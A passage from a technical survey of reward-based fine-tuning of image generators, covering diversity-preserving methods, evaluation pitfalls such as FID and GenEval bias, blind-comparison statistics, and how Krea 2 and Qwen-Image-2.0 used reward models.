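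DiverseGRPO keeps training the early denoising steps but changes both the reward and the penalty. It uses a model called DreamSim to measure how different the images in a group look to people, and sorts them into clusters. If a prompt has N images, each image in a cluster of n earns a bonus of √(N/n). For example, if 14 of 16 elephants face the viewer and 2 stand side-on, each front view earns 1.07 and each side view earns 2.83. In one run, a side view first appeared at training step 720, and the bonus kept such views in the output, while the ordinary method lost them. The penalty applies only to the first four denoising steps and no longer shrinks where the sampler adds more noise.

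Compared with Flow-GRPO at similar quality, DiverseGRPO raised DreamSim variety by 19% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, and by 14% for FLUX.1-dev. ImageReward rose slightly in both cases. However, Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the baseline because they found that it slowed improvement too much for a fair comparison. The advantage over ordinary practice may therefore be smaller. DiverseGRPO's bonus for unusual images can also reward defects, since a deformed elephant can form a cluster of its own. GARDO is safer in this respect because it rewards only good images for being unusual.

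DRIFT, the method from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, modifies GRPO. For each prompt, it generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half, leaving out the extremes. DanceGRPO has an option that does the opposite, selecting the best and worst images. In Liu, Li and colleagues' comparison, leaving out the extremes gave 9% to 31% more variety at the same reward. DRIFT also adds noise to the encoded prompt during training, mostly in the early steps. Adding the same noise only when generating images with the finished model did not help.

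The third change is a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group, capped so that strange, low-quality images can't receive too large a bonus. Liu, Li and colleagues offer a proof that this bonus doesn't change which generator is best. That is hard to reconcile with how they use it, because the total bonus depends on the finished image and so affects which images the generator should produce. A remedy for collapse also has to change which generator is best.

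The comparison of methods used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward. The Vendi score is roughly the number of truly distinct images in a set.

| Training | PickScore, rescaled | DreamSim variety | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 |
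| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 | 42.6 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 43.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 |

On the newer model, DRIFT recovered 34% of the DreamSim variety that GRPO had lost, GARDO 25%, DiverseGRPO 23% and the KL penalty 9%. But DRIFT's reward includes DreamSim, and on the Vendi score, which it doesn't train on, it recovered 21%, hardly more than GARDO's 19%. DRIFT had a larger lead on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where DreamSim variety was 0.748 before training, 0.570 with DRIFT and 0.457 with GARDO. None of the methods recovered most of the variety lost on the newer model. Some of that loss is welcome, because the untrained model's variety includes pictures that ignore the prompt, but these measures don't show how much of the loss is of that kind and how much is variety people would miss.

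To preserve variety, *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) stores earlier images and keeps training on them with the reward gradient, so that types of image the generator has stopped making still influence its weights. DisCo, described in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, targets pictures in which several people have the same face. It penalises close resemblance between faces in the same picture, and the share of unique faces rose from below 50% to 98.6%.

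## Judging whether a trained model is better

The final evaluation needs prompts that the developer didn't use to inspect images during training. The developer picked the checkpoint because it looked good on those earlier prompts, so its results there are too favourable. Automatic scores come first because they are cheap and can rule out a bad checkpoint before anyone pays people to look at images.

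### Prompts and settings

A test should include whole types of object or request that were absent from training, because removing exact copies of the training prompts is not enough. When Zhang and Liu trained an adapter only on spatial relations, it did as well on nine new prompts with familiar objects as on fifty from training, but worse on prompts with unfamiliar objects.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested a public Flow-GRPO adapter for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way. Of the 398 prompts, 258 asked for harder combinations of familiar objects, and 140 used everyday objects that the detector used for the training reward can't recognise. All followed GenEval's sentence templates, which may favour the trained model, so a developer should add requests from real users. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also warns against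 relying on a single set of capabilities.

Both models should start from the same seeds, and each should run at its own best guidance scale. One image per prompt gives a noisy score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports that the standard error of a benchmark score is about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein with one image per prompt, and about half that with four images.

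### Scores from other reward models

A higher training reward shows that the optimiser works, and a higher score from a similar reward model shows little more, because similar models can share weaknesses. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, for example, all have the weakness on spatial relations described earlier. A useful held-out scorer has a different base network from the training reward model and was trained on different comparisons.

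*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule strictly. It strikes out any result that depends on an image encoder used in training or a closely related one. It also compares methods at the first checkpoint where each reaches a given reward, because a model that has learned less has usually kept more variety.

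The developer should choose in advance which metric will decide whether the model has improved, because with enough metrics to choose from, almost any run can look like an improvement. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) compares three amounts of sampling noise for training on PickScore, and the best setting depends on the metric used.

### What FID measures

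FID passes real and generated images through a recognition network, which turns each image into a list of features, and compares the averages and spreads of those features. For a single feature, it is

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in each set. If a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real photographs, a generator with mean 0.5 and the same spread gets 0.25. A generator with the correct mean but half the spread also gets 0.25. People might welcome the shift in the mean and dislike the loss of variety, but FID treats them alike. It also ignores whether each picture matches its own prompt.

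When Xu and colleagues compared six text-to-image models in 2023, the ranking by FID had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ranking by human judges. The judges ranked Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion, first, while FID ranked it fifth. The 0.09 is a rough figure, because it comes from only six models and because the judges saw images made from users' prompts while FID was computed on images made from photo captions. But ImageReward, scored on the same captions as FID, still had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking.

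FID is more useful for measuring drift. Passaro and colleagues compute it between the trained and untrained models' images, using 64 images per prompt. Their values are mostly above 100 and are not comparable with the usual figures, which are computed from 30,000 images. Those figures were between 11 and 26 for Xu and colleagues' six generators. Some methods now train on FID itself, so their developers need another measure.

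### GenEval and its replacement

GenEval has become less accurate even for models that never trained on it. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people check every image that eight generators made for the original benchmark. The automatic score was close to the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022 (44.8% versus 42.5%), but well below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (75.4% versus 93.1%). GenEval's detector learned from photographs in which a dining table usually has chairs or people around it, so it can miss a correctly drawn table standing alone. When a language model first expanded the prompts, people passed about 95% or more of the images from four of the six generators tested this way, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

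An audit in *EPIC* (2026) points the same way. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had failed.

Training on GenEval's detector also biases GenEval scores in the trained model's favour. In Bhatnagar's study, people labelled images from the trained model and images that a filter had selected from the untrained model's output. On the prompts with familiar objects, two versions of the GenEval scorer accepted 81% to 86% of the trained model's correct images, but only 56% to 70% of the filter's. The trained model led by 10 to 17 points on the scorers, compared with 6 or 7 points on people's labels. Flow-GRPO's rise from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval therefore probably overstates the improvement a person would see.

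GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, counts and relations. Human raters judged that the best generator got every element right on only 35.8% of prompts. The automatic scorer, Soft-TIFA, queries a vision-language model about each element and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right answers. A missing element lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43 and the ordinary average is 0.63. Soft-TIFA ranks a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time.

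GenEval 2's automatic evaluator scores images too generously, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6% where people gave it 31.0%, but it mostly ranks generators in the same order as people do. Kamath and colleagues expect that it may also drift from human judgment over time. It works best on its own prompts. *DynEval* (2026) reports that its agreement with human ratings is 0.71 on GenEval 2 and between 0.41 and 0.55 on three other benchmarks.

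### How far automatic judges agree with people

Automatic judges do best on narrow questions. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), automatic pass-or-fail verdicts matched the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), Gemini agreed with the human majority on 86% of 1,200 checks, while a single annotator agreed with the others 94.8% of the time.

Broader judgments are harder. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language model's ratings had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 with people's ratings, similar to the correlations between different people's ratings, but the model was too lenient about unreadable text and other visual defects. Automatic judges also tend to pick a winner where people see none. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people judged that the two images expressed a value about equally strongly in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority vote of three automatic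 judges did so for only 5.

### Comparing with best-of-n

A trained model should beat the filter it would replace, which picks the best of several images from the untrained model. The comparison should also state how much computing time the filter takes. Bhatnagar compared one image from the trained model with the best of 16 from the untrained model, chosen by a vision-language model that was asked whether each image matched the prompt. The filter took 28.7 seconds per prompt on one GPU, and the trained model took 1.75 seconds. The table shows how often each judge found the image correct.

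| Judge | Best of 16, untrained | One image, trained | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| Another vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

The detector resembled the training reward, and it accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but 79% of the filter's. The vision-language judge resembled the model that did the filtering, and it accepted 35% of the filter's wrong images but 19% of the trained model's. The filter had chosen each of its images from 16 candidates, so the wrong ones often had mistakes that vision-language models miss. A judge for this comparison should resemble neither the reward nor the filter, and people should check the selected images.

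The overall difference also depends on the mix of prompts. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, people found the trained model ahead by 36.7 points. On the other 319, the filter was ahead by 2.2 points, well within the margin of error. If half the prompts had asked for a position, the trained model's lead would have been about 17 points instead of 5.5. Results by type of prompt are therefore more informative than the average, as they were for pass@k.

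### Variety across seeds

Scores for single images don't measure variety, so it is measured separately, usually as the average distance between images for the same prompt, using an encoder that played no part in training. Zhang and Liu found that Flow-GRPO reduced this distance from 0.36 to 0.24 over eight seeds, and from 0.39 to 0.22 on spatial relations. Some of this drop occurs because more images match the prompt, but Bhatnagar found that correct images also became more alike. Bhatnagar counted the equivalent of 4.3 clearly different images among 32 for a prompt before training, and 3.1 after.

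### Running a blind comparison

1. Before anyone sees an image, fix the checkpoint, the number of prompts, the question and the treatment of ties.
2. Make one image per prompt with each model and keep whatever comes out. To test a filter, use the image that it selects.
3. Show the two images side by side at the same size, in random order and without the models' names.
4. Ask which image the rater would rather have received for the prompt, and allow a tie. Ask separately which one matches the prompt better.
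5. Use raters who did not build the model, and give some pairs to several raters to measure agreement.

If the trained model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% margin is about

1.96 · √( p · (1 − p) / n )

A 58% win rate over 466 comparisons has a 95% margin of error of 4.5 points, so the plausible range is 53.5% to 62.5%. Over 100 comparisons, the margin is 9.7 points and the range includes 50%, so the same win rate does not establish an improvement. If the true win rate is 58%, a test needs about 300 comparisons for an 80% chance of excluding 50%. If the true rate is 53%, it needs about 2,200.

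Bhatnagar originally planned to have people check only 80 prompts. In that check, the filter was 1.3 points behind the trained model, with a range from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. Checking all 398 prompts narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 10.3 points behind.

Ties reduce the number of decided comparisons. If 140 of 466 comparisons are ties and the trained model wins 58% of the rest, the margin of error grows to 5.4 points. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 55.6% with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Both methods give about equally strong evidence that the models differ, but their win rates are not comparable, so the developer should publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

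Several image pairs for one prompt are not independent, because a model that misreads a prompt tends to do so from every seed. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of comparisons is

n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same prompt, 466 comparisons give about as much information as 245 independent ones, and the margin of error for a 58% win rate is 6.2 percentage points. Adding new prompts is usually more useful than having raters compare more seeds for the same prompts.

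Extra raters per pair add less information than the same number of independent votes. If three people judge each of 466 pairs and any two agree 65% of the time, the margin of error is about 3.2 points. Treating their 1,398 votes as independent would wrongly give 2.6. Careless votes make a real difference look smaller. If a fifth of the votes are random, a true preference rate of 58% appears as 56.4%. Taking the majority vote on each pair makes the difference look larger. If each rater independently prefers the trained model with probability 58% on every pair, the majority of three prefers it 62% of the time.

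### Public arenas

A public arena runs blind comparisons continuously and combines the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 20-point lead means a win rate of only about 53%. The rating reflects the preferences of the site's voters on the site's prompts.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, describes a private copy of such an arena, with 1,200 prompts, nine models and just over 4,000 votes. If the votes were spread evenly over the 36 pairings, each pairing would have about 111 votes and a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The ratings are more precise than this because the Bradley-Terry model also uses results against shared opponents. The ranking matched that of LMArena, a large public arena, although the developer of one of the competing models ran the test.

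Arena votes can contradict older benchmarks. GPT-Image-2 had the highest LMArena rating of six recent models but ranked in the middle on GenEval. The Boogu team's released model scores 0.85 on GenEval, while a version the team considers weaker scores 0.92.

Arenas compare whole systems, so a higher rating may not come from reward training. For example, a version of Boogu that rewrites the prompt before drawing was clearly ahead of the ordinary version on text rendering. To isolate the effect of training, a developer has to enter the generator with and without reward training, using the same prompt handling for both. Voters who see one image per model also can't notice a loss of variety, and they may choose the more attractive picture without checking every detail. If the reward model was trained on votes from the same arena, the rating is no longer an independent test.

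### Reading the results together

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Training score up, human win rate flat | The optimiser works, but there is no evidence of a gain that people value. Check that the test was large enough to detect one. |
| Training score and its relatives up, unrelated scores down | Probable reward exploitation through shared biases |
| GenEval up by much more than human-checked correctness | Some real improvement, plus images that suit the detector |
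| Better than one untrained image, level with best-of-n | Cheaper generation at similar quality, but no evidence of new abilities |
| Ahead of best-of-n on some types of prompt only | A gain beyond that filter on those types; the average depends on the mix |
| Human win rate up, variety down | Better single images, but less choice for users who want several |
| FID worse, human win rate up | A move away from the real photographs that people like |
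| Arena rating up, correctness flat | More appealing images or better prompt handling, not better prompt following |
| 58% win rate over 100 comparisons | No conclusion yet |

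## How released image generators use reward models in training

Krea, a company that sells image and video tools, released its flow model Krea 2 in June 2026. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the model's training from choosing the images to speeding up generation. Krea used reward models late in the process. It first trained the generator on billions of captioned images, then on better ones, then on a small hand-picked set. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning followed, with an optional last stage that trains the generator to work in fewer denoising steps.

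### Supervised tuning before any reward

Krea wanted a generator that covers many styles, so it distrusted automatic beauty scores when choosing training images. A blurred picture may score low even if the photographer wanted the blur. Krea used quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, and did not train the generator more heavily on high-scoring ones.

For supervised tuning, Krea trained separate copies of the generator on attractive images from different visual domains, then averaged the copies' weights. This stage helped correct oversaturated colours and poor textures from earlier training. It probably helps the reward stage too, because many preference scores are too high for saturated images, and reinforcement learning is less able to exploit that bias when the generator rarely makes such images.

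### Preference optimisation and STPO

Krea next trained on pairs of images in two rounds. The first used a large set of synthetic pairs, most of which included at least one image from the generator being trained, so the pairs showed some of its current mistakes. The second used only human choices, all made by people within the company who knew the model's strengths and quirks.

The usual method for training on preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which should make the better image in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Krea found that both became less likely, at different rates, across different mixes of preference data.

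A single number in the latent shows how this can happen. Early in denoising, both images of a pair can lie behind almost the same noisy latent, so one velocity v has to serve for both. Suppose the correct velocity is 0.60 for the better image and 0.50 for the worse one. DPO looks only at the gap between the two squared errors:

(v − 0.50)² − (v − 0.60)² = 0.20 · v − 0.11

This is a straight line, so a larger v always widens the gap.

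| Velocity | Error on the better image | Error on the worse image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

At 0.60, the model's prediction is exactly right for the better image, but DPO still pushes the model to widen the gap between its errors on the two images. At 1.00, that gap is nine times as large as at 0.60, and the model is far worse on both images than it was at 0.55. The reference model's errors only add a constant, so they don't stop this. The push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

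Lee and colleagues point out that moving away from both images would help if both were worse than what the generator already makes, but they aren't always. When they aren't both worse, the generator drifts from what it learned in its initial training, and fine-grained artefacts appear late in the run.

Krea's variant, STPO, modifies the DPO formula and adds a second loss to reduce the drift. Krea has published neither formula, but an obvious candidate for the second loss is the ordinary denoising error on the better image, which would pull v back towards 0.60 in the example. Krea has also not published measurements comparing STPO with plain DPO, so outsiders can't tell how much it helps.

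### Four rewards for the last stage

The reinforcement learning stage uses a GRPO-style method with four rewards, for aesthetics, prompt following, text rendering and artefacts.

The aesthetic reward comes from an open vision-language model that Krea fine-tuned on the data from its preference stage. Those data include many images from Krea 2 itself, so the scorer was trained on images like the ones it later scores. But both stages depend on the same annotators' choices, so any unusual taste they had would influence the generator twice.

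For prompt following, Krea replaces a single overall score with a list of requirements that a judge model can check one by one, much like Ban and colleagues' checklists.

Krea gives no formula for its text reward. The text reward in *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on another image generator, gives partial credit for misspellings, as Flow-GRPO's does. It scores each phrase that the prompt requires and averages the scores, so a poster with one of its two phrases correct and the other missing earns 0.5.

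Krea added the artefact reward because it saw in training that a generator rewarded only for aesthetics and prompt following could learn to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted lettering. People notice these faults easily, but general vision-language judges often missed them, so Krea trained a separate model to detect them. Krea hasn't published its detector's accuracy, so it is hard to compare with Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward.

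### Choosing the training prompts

Because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group, Krea monitors the scores during training and drops or gives less emphasis to prompts that are too easy, too hard, or produce little variation in scores. This can save a lot of computation. For example, with a pass-or-fail reward and groups of 24 images, a prompt that the generator gets right 98% of the time produces a group with no failures, and so nothing to learn from, 62% of the time.

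In their Qwen report, Xu and colleagues describe filtering the prompts for Qwen-Image-2.0 once, before training starts. The untrained generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and the team keeps the prompt only if the highest and lowest scores are far enough apart. This is simpler, but it permanently removes prompts that the untrained generator can't handle but might learn to handle later. A wide range can also mean that the scorer is erratic on that prompt, in which case the filter selects for noise.

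### A disagreement over guidance

Krea left out classifier-free guidance during reinforcement learning, both when generating images and when updating the weights. This saves computation, and the images come from the same version of the model that the update changes. Unguided images soon came much closer to guided ones, and users can still turn on guidance to improve them further.

Xu and colleagues tried the same setting on Qwen-Image-2.0 and rejected it. The reward rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost its ability to imitate styles and draw well-known people. Using guidance for both generation and updates was worse still, and the images eventually became incoherent. They settled on guidance for generation only.

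Each team may be right about its own generator. Xu and colleagues suspect that theirs needs guidance to express everything it learned in its initial training. Krea 2 had already been through preference optimisation, which may have made it less dependent on guidance. However, the Qwen team saw styles and faces disappear while the reward was still rising, so developers who train without guidance would miss such losses if they watched only the reward. Regularly testing prompts that name particular styles and people would help reveal them.

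### The prompt expander

Krea 2 learned mostly from long, detailed captions, but users often type only a few words, so Krea trained a language model to expand short prompts. Another language model made the training data by rewriting long captions as short requests that a user might type, and the expander learned to turn those requests back into the long captions.

Krea then trained the expander with reinforcement learning. The expander rewrites a prompt, Krea 2 generates images from it, and the images' scores become the reward for the rewritten prompt. Further checks test whether the longer prompt is still faithful to the request. Safety checks act as a gate on the whole reward, because violations are too rare for a separate safety score to be useful. Krea picked training prompts that were "hard but not hopeless", so that most groups of results would contain both good and bad ones.

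This training changes the prompts, not the generator, but the images can still lose variety. If one kind of lighting scores well, the expander can write it into every prompt. To prevent this, Krea used the image encoder DINOv3 to measure how much the images in a group differ, and added that measure to the reward. When Krea tried lowering the weight of this term during training, variety collapsed quickly once the weight became too small, so Krea kept the term active throughout.

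Lee and colleagues don't list such a term among the rewards for the generator itself, and they don't report how the variety of its images changed. This is surprising, since Krea built the model for exploring different styles.

### What other developers report

The Qwen team uses reinforcement learning to correct only some of its image generator's faults. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated system that collects failures from tests and users and sorts them by cause. If the generator lacks knowledge, the team adds training data. If the generator can draw the picture but misinterpreted the request, the system improves the prompt rewriter. For alignment failures, the system adjusts the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

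For text-to-image training, the team uses three fine-tuned vision-language models, one each for prompt match, beauty and portrait quality. Each model assigns probabilities to the scores from 1 to 5, and its reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities. If a model assigns 10% to a score of 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the reward is 4.2. An image that fails the most basic requirements, such as showing the right objects in the right number, gets a low score for prompt match however good the rest is. The weights of the three rewards depend on the type of prompt, so portrait quality counts for more when the prompt asks for a portrait.

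Xu and colleagues chose absolute ratings after comparing them with choices between pairs of images. They trained the generator separately against a reward model for each kind of label, and the images looked better with ratings, but the published evidence is only a few sample images. The two sets of annotators also answered different questions, so the label format may not explain the difference.

When the Qwen team trained on all 40 denoising steps, it ran into reward exploitation, and the images deteriorated within a few rounds. Training on a subset of mostly early, noisy steps slowed this, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding about late steps.

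Qwen-Image-2.0 also edits pictures. The team trained one copy of the generator for each task and then combined them by on-policy distillation. A student model, which starts from the untrained generator, makes an image. At every latent on the way, training moves its velocity towards that of the teacher for the task:

loss = Σ ‖ v_student(xₜ, t, c) − v_teacher(xₜ, t, c) ‖²

This stage needs no reward model. The teacher uses guidance and the student does not, so the student learns to produce the effect of guidance with half as many network runs. Xu and colleagues found the results better than those of a single training run on both tasks, but here too they show only sample images. Krea has tested the same technique internally.

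*Mage-Flow* sends each training prompt to exactly one scorer, such as the one for text or the one for aesthetics, instead of combining scores. This leaves no weights to tune within a prompt, but nothing penalises an ugly poster if its prompt is scored only for spelling. Training therefore relies on other prompts to keep the pictures attractive.

Tencent put HunyuanImage 3.0 through supervised tuning, DPO and then MixGRPO. ByteDance used a vision-language model as the reward model for Seedream 3.0.

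| Generator | Stage | Reward or training signal | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krea 2 | Preference optimisation | Synthetic pairs, then in-house human choices (numbers undisclosed) | STPO, a variant of DPO (formula undisclosed) |
| Krea 2 | Reinforcement learning | Aesthetics, prompt checklist, text, artefacts (weights undisclosed) | GRPO-style (exact loss undisclosed) |
| Krea 2's prompt expander | Reinforcement learning | Image quality, faithfulness to the request, variety | GDPO, which scales each reward separately |
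| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | Reinforcement learning | Prompt match, aesthetics, portraits (weights undisclosed) | GRPO-based (exact loss unclear) |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | Distillation | Velocities of the two trained teachers | Squared error |
| Mage-Flow | Reinforcement learning | One scorer per prompt | DiffusionNFT |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse images | DPO |
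| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Reinforcement learning | Visual appeal (reward models undisclosed) | MixGRPO |
| FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, as trained by Arena | Reinforcement learning | Human votes, checklists, vetoes for known exploits | DiffusionNFT |

The Qwen loss is unclear. The team calls its method GRPO-based but generates training images with the ordinary noise-free sampler, while Flow-GRPO's update needs a noisy one. The team may therefore use something closer to DiffusionNFT or advantage-weighted matching, both of which its report cites.

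### How much the reward stage adds

Few developers measure the effect of the reward stage separately. Lee and colleagues give no figures for what reinforcement learning added to Krea 2. They report that the model is among the top ten on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but its data, architecture and earlier training stages also contributed to that ranking. Krea (2026) has released the weights of Krea 2 Raw, a 12-billion-parameter checkpoint from before the additional post-training. Outsiders can compare it with the finished model, but the difference will reflect the combined effect of several stages.

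The Qwen team does publish figures from before and after. On Qwen-Image-Bench, an automatic test with scores out of 100, the overall result rose from 55.23 to 57.84. The gains by category are unexpected:

| Category | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Match with the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
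| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |

Prompt match and aesthetics improved least, although two of the three rewards target them. The test's definitions may differ from the reward models', or the rewards may have improved other qualities indirectly. In blind votes on a public arena, the model's rating rose 78 points, from 1,115 to 1,193, which means winning about 61% of comparisons with the earlier version. But the finished model had also gone through distillation, and Xu and colleagues give no scores for the text-to-image teacher alone, so the figures describe the two stages together.

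Ban and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reward training, because they started from generators that other companies had already released and added only their own reward training. Ideogram 4, which started out much stronger than FLUX.2-dev, gained about 20 points on the Arena leaderboard, from 1,204 to 1,224. That is about a third of FLUX.2-dev's gain. If the published margins of 4 points for the original and 13 for the trained version are 95% margins, the true gain is somewhere between 6 and 33 points. The same recipe seems able to help a better generator much less, so one developer's gain doesn't reliably predict another's.

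Neither Krea nor the Qwen team reports how its generator after reinforcement learning compares with best-of-n filtering of the same generator before reinforcement learning. It is therefore unclear from their reports whether reinforcement learning gave these models new abilities or mainly made good images more frequent.

### Filtering as a paid option

Some products still filter generated images instead of relying on training alone. Krea's later model, Krea 3, is mainly for editing images, and Krea sells an "Ultra" mode for it that generates several candidates, checks them against the prompt and the user's reference images, and returns the best one. The mode needs at least one reference image, can take several minutes and adds $0.20 to the price of an image, which otherwise starts at $0.03. Krea doesn't say how many candidates it generates or what kind of model chooses between them.

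Krea 3 has also had reward training, since Krea lists reinforcement learning and preference optimisation among the subjects of its technical report. The company therefore filters the output of a generator it has already trained this way. The prices fit the earlier break-even calculation, since filtering suits customers who need only a few very good images.
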